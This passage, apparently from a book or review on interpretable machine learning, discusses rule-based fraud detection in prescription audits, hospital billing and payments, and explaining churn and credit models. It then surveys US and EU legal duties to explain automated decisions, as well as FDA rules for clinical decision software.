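Su and colleagues' second example is the fraud auditor, for which they cite an IBM project described in *Computer-Aided Auditing of Prescription Drug Claims* (Iyengar, Hermiz and Natarajan, 2013). The researchers worked with the audit team of a large American health plan to look for prescribers, pharmacies and patients connected with unusual amounts of drugs that people abuse or resell.

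Most auditing software searches for fraud with fixed rules of thumb, which can produce more alerts than auditors can review and miss schemes that nobody anticipated. Iyengar's group instead learned rules for ordinary prescribing and looked for prescribers who departed from them. The group could not learn fraud rules from past cases because the plan knew of only a few confirmed frauds, and confirming more takes long and expensive investigations.

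### A rule list for ordinary prescribing

The project covered four classes of drugs: narcotic painkillers, tranquilizers, amphetamines, and other stimulants. For each class, a rule list predicts its share of the prescriptions written when a certain kind of patient sees a certain kind of prescriber. The researchers learned the lists from 8.1 million prescriptions that 99,000 prescribers wrote for 2.3 million patients in 2011.

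The patient features were sex, age band and the other classes of drugs the patient had recently taken. For prescribers, the group first tried registered specialties, but doctors report these themselves, and many entries were missing or inconsistent. The group instead used each prescriber's five most frequent diagnoses and five most frequent procedures.

The program builds each line of the list by adding one condition at a time, and it stops when no further condition makes a statistically significant difference. The fourth line of the tranquilizer list grew like this, where a case is one combination of prescriber, patient and pharmacy:

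| Conditions so far | Cases | Tranquilizers as a share of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None (all cases that the first three lines leave over) | 1,669,832 | 2.2% |
| "Disturbance of conduct" is among the prescriber's top five diagnoses | 6,415 | 20.5% |
| AND psychiatric evaluation and therapy is among the top five procedures | 2,252 | 38.7% |
| AND two more conditions | 2,106 | 40.2% |

On the half of the data that the program had not seen, the tranquilizer rate for this line was 36.2%. A prescriber who treats conduct disorders can therefore give tranquilizers in more than a third of prescriptions without standing out. The next line starts with patients who take arthritis drugs, adds 18 more conditions, and covers 321,580 cases with a tranquilizer rate of only 0.47%.

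To choose a condition, the program asks how much better two separate rates describe the data than one common rate. For a group of n prescriptions, k of them for the drug, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of how probable the data are at the group's own rate) is:

L(k, n) = k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)

Iyengar and colleagues give an example with 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of them for the drug. One condition splits them into a group of 400 with 19 of the drug prescriptions and a group of 600 with one. Another splits them into a group of nine with five and a group of 991 with 15. With a single rate, the log-likelihood is L(20, 1,000) = −98.04. The two splits improve on it as follows:

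L(19, 400) + L(1, 600) = −83.83, a gain of 14.21

L(5, 9) + L(15, 991) = −83.93, a gain of 14.11

The program picks the first split because the evidence from its 400 prescriptions is slightly stronger than the evidence from the nine in the second, even though the group of nine has a rate of 56%. FOIL, an older rule learner, would pick the second. It multiplies the number of drug prescriptions in the new group by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the rate rises, which gives 24.0 for the group of nine and 23.7 for the group of 400. The two splits are close to a tie on both measures.

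### Scoring a prescriber

The same function measures how far a prescriber departs from the norm. Suppose that A prescriptions reach one line of the list, F of them for the drug, and that one prescriber wrote a of these prescriptions, f of them for the drug. The prescriber's score for that line is:

score = L(f, a) + L(F − f, A − a) − L(F, A)

Suppose a line has 1,000 prescriptions, 100 of them for narcotics, and one prescriber wrote 50 of the 1,000. At the normal rate of 10%, five of those 50 would be for narcotics, but the prescriber wrote 20 narcotics prescriptions.

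score = L(20, 50) + L(80, 950) − L(100, 1,000) = −33.65 − 274.49 + 325.08 = 16.94

The score is a logarithm, so a score of 16.94 means the records are e^16.94, or about 23 million, times more probable if the prescriber has a separate rate than if everyone shares one. A prescriber with two narcotic prescriptions out of five has the same 40% rate but scores only 1.57, a factor of less than five. One prescriber's patients usually fall under several lines, so the program adds up the scores, counting a line's score as negative if the prescriber's rate was below normal for that line.

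With 99,000 prescribers, some will have high scores by luck. The researchers therefore simulated the whole data set many times. In each simulation, they randomly chose which prescriptions were for the drug, using each line's normal rate, and recorded the highest score of any prescriber. A real score higher than the highest score in every one of 999 simulations has a p-value of 1 in 1,000. Testing each prescriber separately at that level instead would flag about 99 of them by chance alone.

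This procedure rules out luck but not other innocent explanations. The simulation treats all prescriptions under the same line of the list as equally likely to be for the drug. One line gives a normal narcotics rate of 52% for patients who see prescribers performing joint surgery. The data did not link patients to their own diagnoses and procedures, so the list could not separate patients who had surgery from those who came for a consultation. A surgeon who operates on nearly every patient could therefore have a very small p-value for a legitimate reason.

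### What the audit found

The lists ranged in length from 29 lines or segments (amphetamines) to 127 (narcotics). Their AUCs on the held-back half of the data were between 0.81 and 0.91. The AUCs measure how well the lists predict who gets a drug, not how well the scores detect fraud.

Four of the ten highest-scoring prescribers of narcotics show what the comparison adds:

| Rank | All prescriptions | Narcotics written | Narcotics expected | Score |
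|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,245 | 849 | 103 | 1,771 |
| 2 | 4,072 | 2,504 | 1,223 | 1,273 |
| 3 | 746 | 643 | 85 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 3,010 | 646 | 78 | 1,025 |

An auditor who ranked prescribers by their number of narcotic prescriptions would have put the second prescriber at the top. Ranking by the share of narcotics would have put the third at the top, at 86%. The fifth would hardly have stood out with a share of 21%, which was below the 30% listed as normal for the second. But the normal share for the fifth prescriber's patients was under 3%.

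All the known fraud cases involving narcotics had very abnormal scores. This is encouraging, but Iyengar and colleagues say there were only a few such cases, without giving a number, and the result doesn't show how many honest prescribers scored just as high. Investigators planned to review a sample of the flagged prescribers but had not done so when the report came out.

The researchers also tested whether the ranking depended on which data they used. They randomly split a set of narcotics data in half and learned one list from each half. One list had 60 segments and the other had 66, and they differed mostly in the small segments. The first line of each list gave young children a very low rate, and the two versions of that line disagreed on fewer than 20 of more than 400,000 cases. When the researchers applied both lists to all the data, the same ten prescribers ranked highest, so an auditor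 would have started with the same people using either list. The top five were in the same order, and the next five were in a slightly different order.

None of these lists is sparse. The three narcotics lines the report describes have 21, 29 and 62 conditions, and the whole narcotics list uses 506 different features. Experts who reviewed some of the conditions recognized known interactions between drugs and diseases, but nobody can keep 62 conditions in mind. The auditor instead sees that this prescriber wrote 849 narcotic prescriptions, when one would expect 103 for similar patients and practices. That comparison is easy to understand and a good reason to open a file. The long rules become a problem later if the prescriber objects that the comparison group was wrong, because the conditions define that group.

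A program can also learn its rules for normal behaviour from fraudulent cases. If a rule covered only a few cases and most came from dishonest prescribers, the program would learn their rate as normal and nobody under that rule would stand out. Iyengar's group hoped experts would notice such a rule when they checked the list.

### Hospitals compared with their peers

A later study, *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025), applied comparisons of this kind to hospitals, again without examples of known fraud, though it did not learn rules. It examined the 7.3 million claims that 2,207 hospitals sent in 2017 to Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare pays a fixed price for each stay, based on a billing code. The code depends on the diagnoses and procedures the hospital reports, so a hospital can earn more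 by reporting patients as sicker than they are.

The researchers searched for such hospitals in three ways. One looks for odd patterns among more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. Another estimates how much a hospital adds to the cost of care after allowing for each patient's medical history over the previous five years. The third compares each hospital's billing codes with those of its peers, meaning hospitals that treat similar patients or offer similar services:

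excess per stay = sum over all codes of price × (hospital's share of stays − peers' share of stays)

Suppose, with invented prices, that a spinal fusion pays $40,000 with major complications and $25,000 without. A spine hospital reports complications in 60% of its fusions, and its peers report them in 30%. The excess is 40,000 × 0.3 − 25,000 × 0.3 = $4,500 per stay. This number is also the explanation, because an auditor can see which code causes it and ask for those patients' records. The search for odd codes is harder to explain, and the researchers use SHAP, a post-hoc method, for that part.

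A voting procedure merges all the results into one ranking. To check the ranking, Shekhar and colleagues collected thousands of US Department of Justice press releases about cases involving Medicare. About one hospital in 12 appears in them, so a random 50 would include about four of these hospitals. The top 50 of the ranking included 21, or 4.9 times the rate for random choice.

This is better evidence than the drug audit had, but the comparison could understate or overstate the ranking's accuracy. The other 29 hospitals, which are missing from the press releases, are not necessarily false alarms. They may be honest, or the government may never have looked at them. The top-ranked hospitals are nearly all in cities and tend to have more patients, and the Justice Department also names city hospitals more often, which alone could explain some of the overlap. The researchers also counted a hospital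 as named when a press release mentioned only its chain.

They repeated the test on patients who came through the emergency room, because those patients have less choice of hospital. The advantage over random choice fell from 4.9 times to 1.4 times. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop, but the drop is also consistent with the concern that the full ranking picks out hospitals that attract unusually sick people.

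Comparing hospitals with each other also fails to reveal exaggeration if they all do it a little, because none of them looks unusual. The drug audit has the same limit.

### Payment fraud and the price of a false alarm

Confirmed cases are easier to find for stolen cards and hijacked accounts, because customers dispute payments they didn't make. Programs can therefore learn rules for fraud directly. But nearly all payments are legitimate, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

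The fraud detection system mentioned earlier scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, some 3,400 of them fraudulent. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 42,000 honest transactions a day. If it caught half the frauds, analysts would see about 25 false alarms for each real case.

Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, write that fraud rules typically have to keep the false alarm rate under 2%, since false alarms annoy honest customers, lose business and overload reviewers. Ordinary rule learners minimize overall errors without such a limit. RIFF, which the group developed at the fraud detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, builds in the limit and works in two steps.

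First, it grows decision trees on part of the data. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends is a series of conditions joined by AND, so each path can serve as a clause. Then it selects clauses using a different part of the data. It adds the clause with the highest precision (the share of flagged cases that really are fraud) to the rule set, removes the cases that clause flags, and recalculates the precision of the remaining clauses. It repeats this until the rule set reaches the permitted false positive rate.

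Here is an invented example with three clauses:

| Clause | Frauds flagged | Honest cases flagged | Precision | Precision after removing A's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 75% | – |
| B | 28 | 12 | 70% | 27% (3 frauds, 8 honest) |
| C | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

RIFF picks clause A first. It picks C next, even though C is the worst of the three clauses on its own, because A already catches 25 of the 28 frauds that B catches.

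The researchers tested it on a million synthetic bank account applications, 3.5 million real payments from a private source, and 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted. The table shows recall, the share of frauds (or defaults) that each method caught at a false positive rate of 1%. FIGS adds up the predictions of several small trees. FIGU is the group's variant, in which each tree ignores the cases that another tree already catches.

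| Method | Bank accounts | Real payments | Card defaults | Rules used for real payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (opaque) | 25.2% | 53.1% | 8.4% | – |
| Experts' rules | – | 15.8% | – | 13 |
| One decision tree | 16.0% | 31.5% | 6.3% | – |
| FIGS | 21.0% | 39.4% | 6.7% | – |
| RIFF, from one tree | 18.4% | 36.2% | 13.9% | 17.8 |
| RIFF, from FIGS | 15.8% | 31.1% | 13.6% | 9.2 |
| RIFF, from FIGU | 15.5% | 38.2% | 10.4% | 3.4 |

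On the real payments, an average of 3.4 learned rules caught more than twice as much fraud as the 13 rules that data scientists had tuned by hand. Martins and colleagues don't report what target the data scientists were tuning for, so a hand-tuned set aimed at this limit might have done better. Still, the size of the gap makes a strong case for learning rules from data at the many banks that still depend on handwritten ones.

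The opaque model caught 15 more of every 100 frauds than the best rule set. That is a lot of extra fraud to miss for the sake of readability if the rules are used alone, but it matters less to the institutions that run rules alongside an opaque model. The rules did better on the card defaults, but this was the smallest data set and all the methods missed most of the defaults.

The result may also be more complex than the number of rules suggests, because a path through a tree can contain many conditions. The group acknowledges that single rules may be long. They want short rule sets partly because experts have to review what a rule flagged and revise the rule by hand when fraud changes.

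At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of flagged cases that are real fraud depends on how common fraud is. In the private data, 7% of the payments were fraudulent, so about 74% of the cases flagged by the 3.4 rules would be real fraud. If fraud made up 0.08% of payments, as in the system with 4.2 million transactions a day, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 3%. The false positive limit there would have to be far stricter than 1%, and the rules would catch fewer frauds.

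### Rule sets that miss their target later

A bank may also set a target for precision, say 75%, and choose a rule set that meets it on last month's data. In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026), who work for the identity verification company Socure, studied how often a rule set chosen this way still meets the target afterwards.

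The method starts with ten short rules and tests every combination of up to four, 385 in all. With so many combinations, some will look good by luck, and a bank would pick those. The method therefore calculates the lowest plausible precision for each combination, corrected for the number tested, and accepts only combinations for which this value meets the target. The correction is severe enough that a combination whose 20 alerts all turned out to be fraud would still miss a target of 75%. Its lowest plausible precision would be 86% if it were the only combination tested, but falls to 64% when 385 are tested.

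In one simulation, fraud patterns changed from month to month. Readable rule sets that had met the 75% target on earlier data met it later in only 24% of cases. Those that also passed the stricter check met it in 73% of cases, but in three quarters of the simulated data sets no rule set passed, which would have left the bank with none to use. When the patterns stayed the same, the check never failed. It accounts for chance in the old data, but no calculation on old data can account for later changes in fraud patterns.

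Pande and Zeng also tried their method on a version of the synthetic bank account data that RIFF's developers had used. Their tree yielded only five candidate rules, and the rule sets selected from these caught less than 1% of the fraud. Their false positive rate was under 0.02%, far below the limit of 5%, so there was room for more rules. RIFF caught 18% of the fraud under a stricter limit of 1%. The set-ups differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that RIFF's developers had raised the share of fraud in the training samples to 30%. With only about 1% fraud, few paths through a tree end in a group that is mostly fraudulent. Collecting candidate rules well can evidently matter more than choosing carefully among them.

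### When criminals respond to the rules

A thief who learns that a bank checks payments above $500 can avoid the check by stealing $499, whereas a disease doesn't change when a hospital adopts a new rule list. If a fraud rule is short, a leak like this reveals the whole rule.

Keeping the rules secret helps only to some extent, since a thief can learn from every rejected payment. By halving the range each time, a thief can narrow down a cut-off between $0 and $1,000 to a range of less than $10 in seven attempts. This would work just as well against an opaque model with the same cut-off. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real series of payments in which somebody rapidly tried several cards for the same amount and, after repeated rejections, kept trying with a lower amount.

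Banks therefore have to keep changing their rules. RUDOLF, a 2016 system that Pande and Zeng describe, suggests changes to existing rules as payment patterns shift and prompts experts for feedback. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) describe a system that leaves more of this work to language models and test it on payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

In SR-Fraud, one language model reads a payment along with the customer's recent history and returns only a risk rating from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5 unless a rule releases them. Once a week, a second language model reviews the frauds that got through and proposes conditions that might have caught them. An ordinary program combines these into short clauses, each with a condition on the amount and one or two others, and tests them on past outcomes. It adds at most five new clauses a week and removes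 old ones that no longer work. A clause can block a payment rated 3, and a separate release rule can approve one rated 4.

A clause is admitted only if a cautious estimate of its precision, which allows for small samples, beats the system's usual precision by a margin. This estimate is 65% for a clause that was right on 8 of 10 payments and 76% for one that was right on 80 of 100.

The researchers replayed all 813 confirmed frauds from nine weeks of past payments, along with a sample of the honest payments. Adding the rules to the best language model they tried raised recall by 7.3 percentage points, precision by 5.4, and the share of stolen money that the system stopped by 19.3. The system still blocked about 6% of the payments in the sample, so the improvement did not come from blocking more payments.

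But the rules could not deal with a new attack while it was happening, because customers take time to dispute a payment and outcomes in the replay became available two weeks late. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 frauds. The language model without any rules caught 38 percentage points more of them than a conventional tree-based model that was never retrained. Adding the rules, all learned from earlier fraud, raised the lead to 42 points. Regularly retraining a conventional model gained only nine points over the same baseline. Most of the protection against the new attack therefore came from the language model, which is opaque. The readable rules helped most with frauds involving large sums.

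Once a rule is in use, the company also can't tell whether a customer it blocked was a thief, because nobody disputes a payment that never went through. Tan and colleagues estimate this from similar payments with a rating of 3 that the system had let through. The replay also can't show how criminals would respond to the new rules, because the people in the recorded data were reacting to whatever Coinbase had in place at the time.

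### What a flag justifies

A payment series can match a good rule and still probably be legitimate, as the rejected-card pattern shows. A rule based on this pattern matches 3.95% of the series with a fraudulent target and 0.25% of those with a legitimate one, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 series are fraudulent. The rule would match about 40 of those and about 248 of the others. About six in seven matches would be legitimate, perhaps from people whose card kept failing and who tried another. A match can be enough reason for an analyst to review the series, but hardly enough to close somebody's account.

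Iyengar and colleagues point out that abnormal prescribing can come from missing or wrong data, or from circumstances that the claims don't record. A mistaken audit wastes the investigators' time and can also hurt patients, since people with chronic pain may worry that closer scrutiny of narcotics will make them lose a treatment that works.

Even when a flagged organization has broken the law, the reason for the flag may have nothing to do with the offence. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022), the working paper that preceded their hospital study, looked closely at two hospitals. The one at the top of the ranking had settled with the Justice Department twice. The analysis pointed to vague diagnosis codes and a high share of expensive heart operations, but the larger settlement concerned improper payments to doctors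 for referring patients. An auditor who relied on the explanation would have looked in the wrong place for those payments.

The Justice Department had never named the other hospital, which was fifth in the ranking. Nearly all its extra cost came from two billing codes, one for heart failure with major complications and one for joint replacement. The researchers state that this is not evidence of fraud, and they don't accuse the hospital of any. An auditor could still use it, for example by pulling a sample of the heart failure records to see whether the complications were real.

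Cases against hospitals rarely begin with data. Of 449 Justice Department press releases that mention the hospitals in the published study, 55% contain the word "whistleblower", 3% contain "data" and none mentions machine learning. Whistleblowers may know what a manager told the billing staff to do, which isn't recorded in claims data. A computed comparison can help investigators decide which of several thousand hospitals to visit and which records to request first. Shekhar and colleagues recommend their explanations for this purpose, but say the explanations don't meet the legal standard for evidence of fraud.

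## Business decisions and the legal duty to give reasons

Su and colleagues expected business decision makers to need reasons, as doctors and fraud auditors do. Examples include a phone company manager who wants to know which customers are about to leave and a lender deciding on a loan. The manager can do without reasons if the predictions are good enough, but the lender often has to provide them because people who are refused a loan have a legal right to know why.

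### Which customers will leave

Two studies of customer loss looked for rules that managers could read and believe. In *Domain Knowledge Integration in Data Mining Using Decision Tables*, Lima, Mues and Baesens (2009) turned rules learned from telecom companies' data into a table of conditions and predictions. They also wrote an algorithm that searches the table for patterns that contradict common sense. For instance, if the table predicts that customers with one complaint will leave but otherwise identical customers with five will stay, a manager will want to know why before spending money based on those predictions.

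Verbeke, Martens and colleagues (2011), in *Building Comprehensible Customer Churn Prediction Models with Advanced Rule Induction Techniques*, compared RIPPER and other methods with AntMiner+, a rule learner that lets the user specify in advance the expected direction of a variable's effect. They concluded that only AntMiner+ gave rules that were accurate, readable and consistent with what managers know.

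Whether the company needs a reason depends on what it plans to do. It needs only a ranking to send the same discount to every customer who is likely to leave. Suppose a rule set and an opaque model each pick 1,000 customers, and 300 of the rule set's picks are about to leave, compared with 350 of the opaque model's. If the discount persuades a third of those leavers to stay, the rule set saves 100 customers and the opaque model about 117. The rule set does better only if knowing the reason lets the company make an offer that persuades more than 39% of its 300 leavers to stay.

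As in medicine, the reason given for a prediction need not be a cause of the outcome. Customers who call the helpline three times may tend to leave because of the problems they call about, in which case closing the helpline won't keep them.

Trust did influence one insurer's choice of method. In *Rulex Platform*, Muselli, Verda and colleagues (2024) describe a large Italian insurance company that wanted to catch false car accident claims. Its experts had their own rules, and insurance experts often find it hard to trust an opaque model completely, so the company chose a system that combined four expert rules with 71 learned ones. All five researchers work for Rulex, which sells the software.

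On 41,458 test claims, the combined rules caught 384 of the 440 frauds but also flagged 8,836 honest claims, or 23 for every fraud caught. This false positive rate of 21.5% is more than ten times the 2% limit that RIFF's developers consider typical. One learned rule labels a claim fraudulent if the policy began after 16 September 2012 and belongs to certain classes. A claims handler can quickly understand that rule but could hardly give it to a customer as a reason for suspicion.

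### One applicant and two lenders

An invented loan application shows how a rule set supplies reasons to the person it affects. A woman earns $42,000 a year and owes $26,000. She has been in her job for three years, rents her home, and has $4,000 in savings, a five-year credit history and one late payment.

The first lender's rule set predicts who should be refused, namely anyone with two or more late payments, OR anyone with an income under $50,000 AND debts of $20,000 or more. The applicant meets only the second clause, so the reasons for her refusal are her income and her debts. She can also see from them how to get the loan, by either raising her income to at least $50,000 or reducing her debts below $20,000.

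The second lender's rule set predicts who should be approved, and she fails every clause:

| Approve if | Her record |
|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 AND debts under $20,000 | $42,000; $26,000 |
| At least five years in the job AND owns a home | Three years; rents |
| Savings of at least $10,000 AND a credit history of at least eight years | $4,000; five years |

As with the heart rule, a complete reason takes one failed condition from each clause, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reasons here. Suppose the lender names her income, her time in the job and her savings. Two years later she has fixed all three, but she still rents and has the same debts, and her credit history is now seven years long. The lender refuses her again because each clause still has one failed condition. The first letter correctly and completely explained the refusal, but it was useless as advice because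 she needs to meet both conditions of a single clause to get the loan.

### What American lenders must tell her

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles an applicant who is refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days to answer a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

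Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The first lender can comply easily by naming income and debts. The second has six failed conditions, too many to list helpfully according to the commentary. For point scores, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. A rule set doesn't assign points to individual factors, so the second lender needs another method, which the commentary allows. It could report the clause the applicant came closest to meeting, but she failed two conditions in each of the three clauses, so no clause is closest.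 The rule set itself doesn't prevent the lender from choosing the reasons least likely to cause an argument.

Because a notice need not explain how a factor counted, a true reason can also be uninformative. In the credit example from Dash's group, a customer can be a high risk with fewer than five accounts or with seven or more, so a notice that gives "number of accounts" as a reason could go to someone with too few or to someone with too many.

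In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that the agency dropped several documents on credit refusals by AI or complex models. In *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents* (2025), the CFPB argued, among other things, that agencies should bind the public only through regulations and decisions in individual cases.

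The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders must still give accurate reasons whatever model they use. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the law firm Venable, suggests that companies record how their policies match the law itself. It also warns that state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and that courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

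ECOA covers only creditors. According to a later CFPB circular (Federal Register, 2024), a separate law on credit reports requires notices from anyone who acts against a person because of one, including employers, landlords and insurers.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, known as CK, asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

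The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law requires.

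The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even if its model is complex, the company must explain which data it used and how, so that the person can understand and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible.

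The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented loan applicant, the second lender could say that it would have approved her with an income of $50,000 and debts under $20,000. This contrastive explanation tells her what would have led to a loan, which the three true reasons did not.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. Disclosure is riskier for a lender with a sparse rule set, since a few lines could reveal its whole method.

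This right applies only when a decision is fully automated, whereas Su's argument assumes that a person makes the final decision. But the right can still apply in some of those cases. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The AI Act and its exception for fraud

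The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a program's help. If such a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 lets them demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

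It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) both keep August 2026 as the general date.

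Formally, the right in Article 86 already applies, but it depends on the uses in Annex III being classified as high-risk, and the rule that classifies them has been postponed. The amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this exemption covers every private lender's current system, so an applicant who relied on Article 86 alone in December 2026 would have a weak case. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

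The entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, also mentions this exception in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment didn't change the substance of the list, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms. Once the right under Article 86 takes full effect, a bank must therefore be ready to explain a refused loan, but not a payment that its fraud system blocked.

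Withholding reasons makes it harder for thieves to learn the rules, but it also affects honest people, like the 8,836 whose claims the Italian insurer's rules flagged. These claimants may still have rights under the GDPR if the insurer rejects a claim automatically, but they probably don't if an employee investigates the claim and then decides.

### Software whose basis a doctor can review

American law on medical software comes closest to Su's argument, because the reasons go to the professional who decides. Software that helps with diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress exempted software that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

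1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

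For the last criterion, the FDA recommends disclosing the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, all in plain language. It also recommends showing the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing values.

One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails only this test. It learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinics, and its maker describes its purpose, users and overall performance. But the program counts as a device because doctors can't tell which facts from the patient's record it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables led to the recommendation.

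A sparse rule makes some of this easy to disclose, but it doesn't guarantee an exemption. Software that applied the Parkinson's rule directly to voice recordings would be a device however short the rule was, because it would analyse a signal. A program that calculates the seizure score 2HELPS2B is a device if it finds the EEG patterns itself. It might qualify for the exemption if a specialist reads the EEG and types in the findings, since the FDA treats a professional's written report on a heart tracing as medical information.

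The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a device. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry rely too much on a computer's advice because they have no time to consider other information. It makes no exception for rules that can be read in five seconds. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has still not explained what counts as "time-critical".

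### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

None of these laws requires a readable model. They differ in what the company has to provide, and so in how far a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model can satisfy them.

| Law | Who gets the reasons | What they must get | Could a post-hoc explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refused applicants | A list of the main factors | Yes, if those factors really produced the refusal |
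| GDPR | People subject to a fully automated decision, if they ask | An understandable description of the procedure and how it used their data | Probably, if it is true of the model applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk systems, if they ask | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably |
| US exemption for medical software | Health professionals | Inputs, method, data, validation results and key variables | Possibly, as one part of the disclosure |

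For American lenders, the difficulty is giving accurate reasons. The 2022 circular warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some opaque models. The warning no longer has official status, but the commentary still requires reasons that describe the factors actually scored. If a notice cites income when the model's output depended mainly on something else, the notice is wrong even if the refusal was sound. A lender with a rule set may struggle to choose which failed conditions to cite, but it knows that each one was part of the decision.

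The European court's suggestion is easier to follow with an opaque model, because the company can, for example, raise the applicant's income and run the model again to see whether the result changes. The answer is exact for that applicant but may not show what the model does with others. Article 86 requires even less explanation of the model, since its wording concerns the decision and the system's part in it.

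The FDA's guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and doesn't mention post-hoc explanations. A list of key variables from such a method could fill one of the gaps in the mammogram example, but the maker would still have to disclose the inputs and the test data. A maker that can't do so may still sell the software as a device under FDA supervision, which can include showing before sale that the software is safe and effective. London proposed a similar approach for opaque models.

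## What sparse rules cost in accuracy and how far their reasons can be relied on

A company can often meet its legal duties with an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions that can seriously harm somebody call for a model people can read instead. She helped to develop Bayesian Rule Lists, falling rule lists, CORELS and RiskSLIM, so she is both an expert and an advocate. Her two main claims are that readable models usually lose little accuracy and that post-hoc explanations often misdescribe what an opaque model does.

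### The case against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or the number of late payments. On such data, she writes, complex models like neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list once somebody has prepared the features well. (Boosted trees are long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.)

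Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed data set can't show.

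Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to look for a simple model. Many models can fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set, and suspects that a large set probably contains a simple model. This doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

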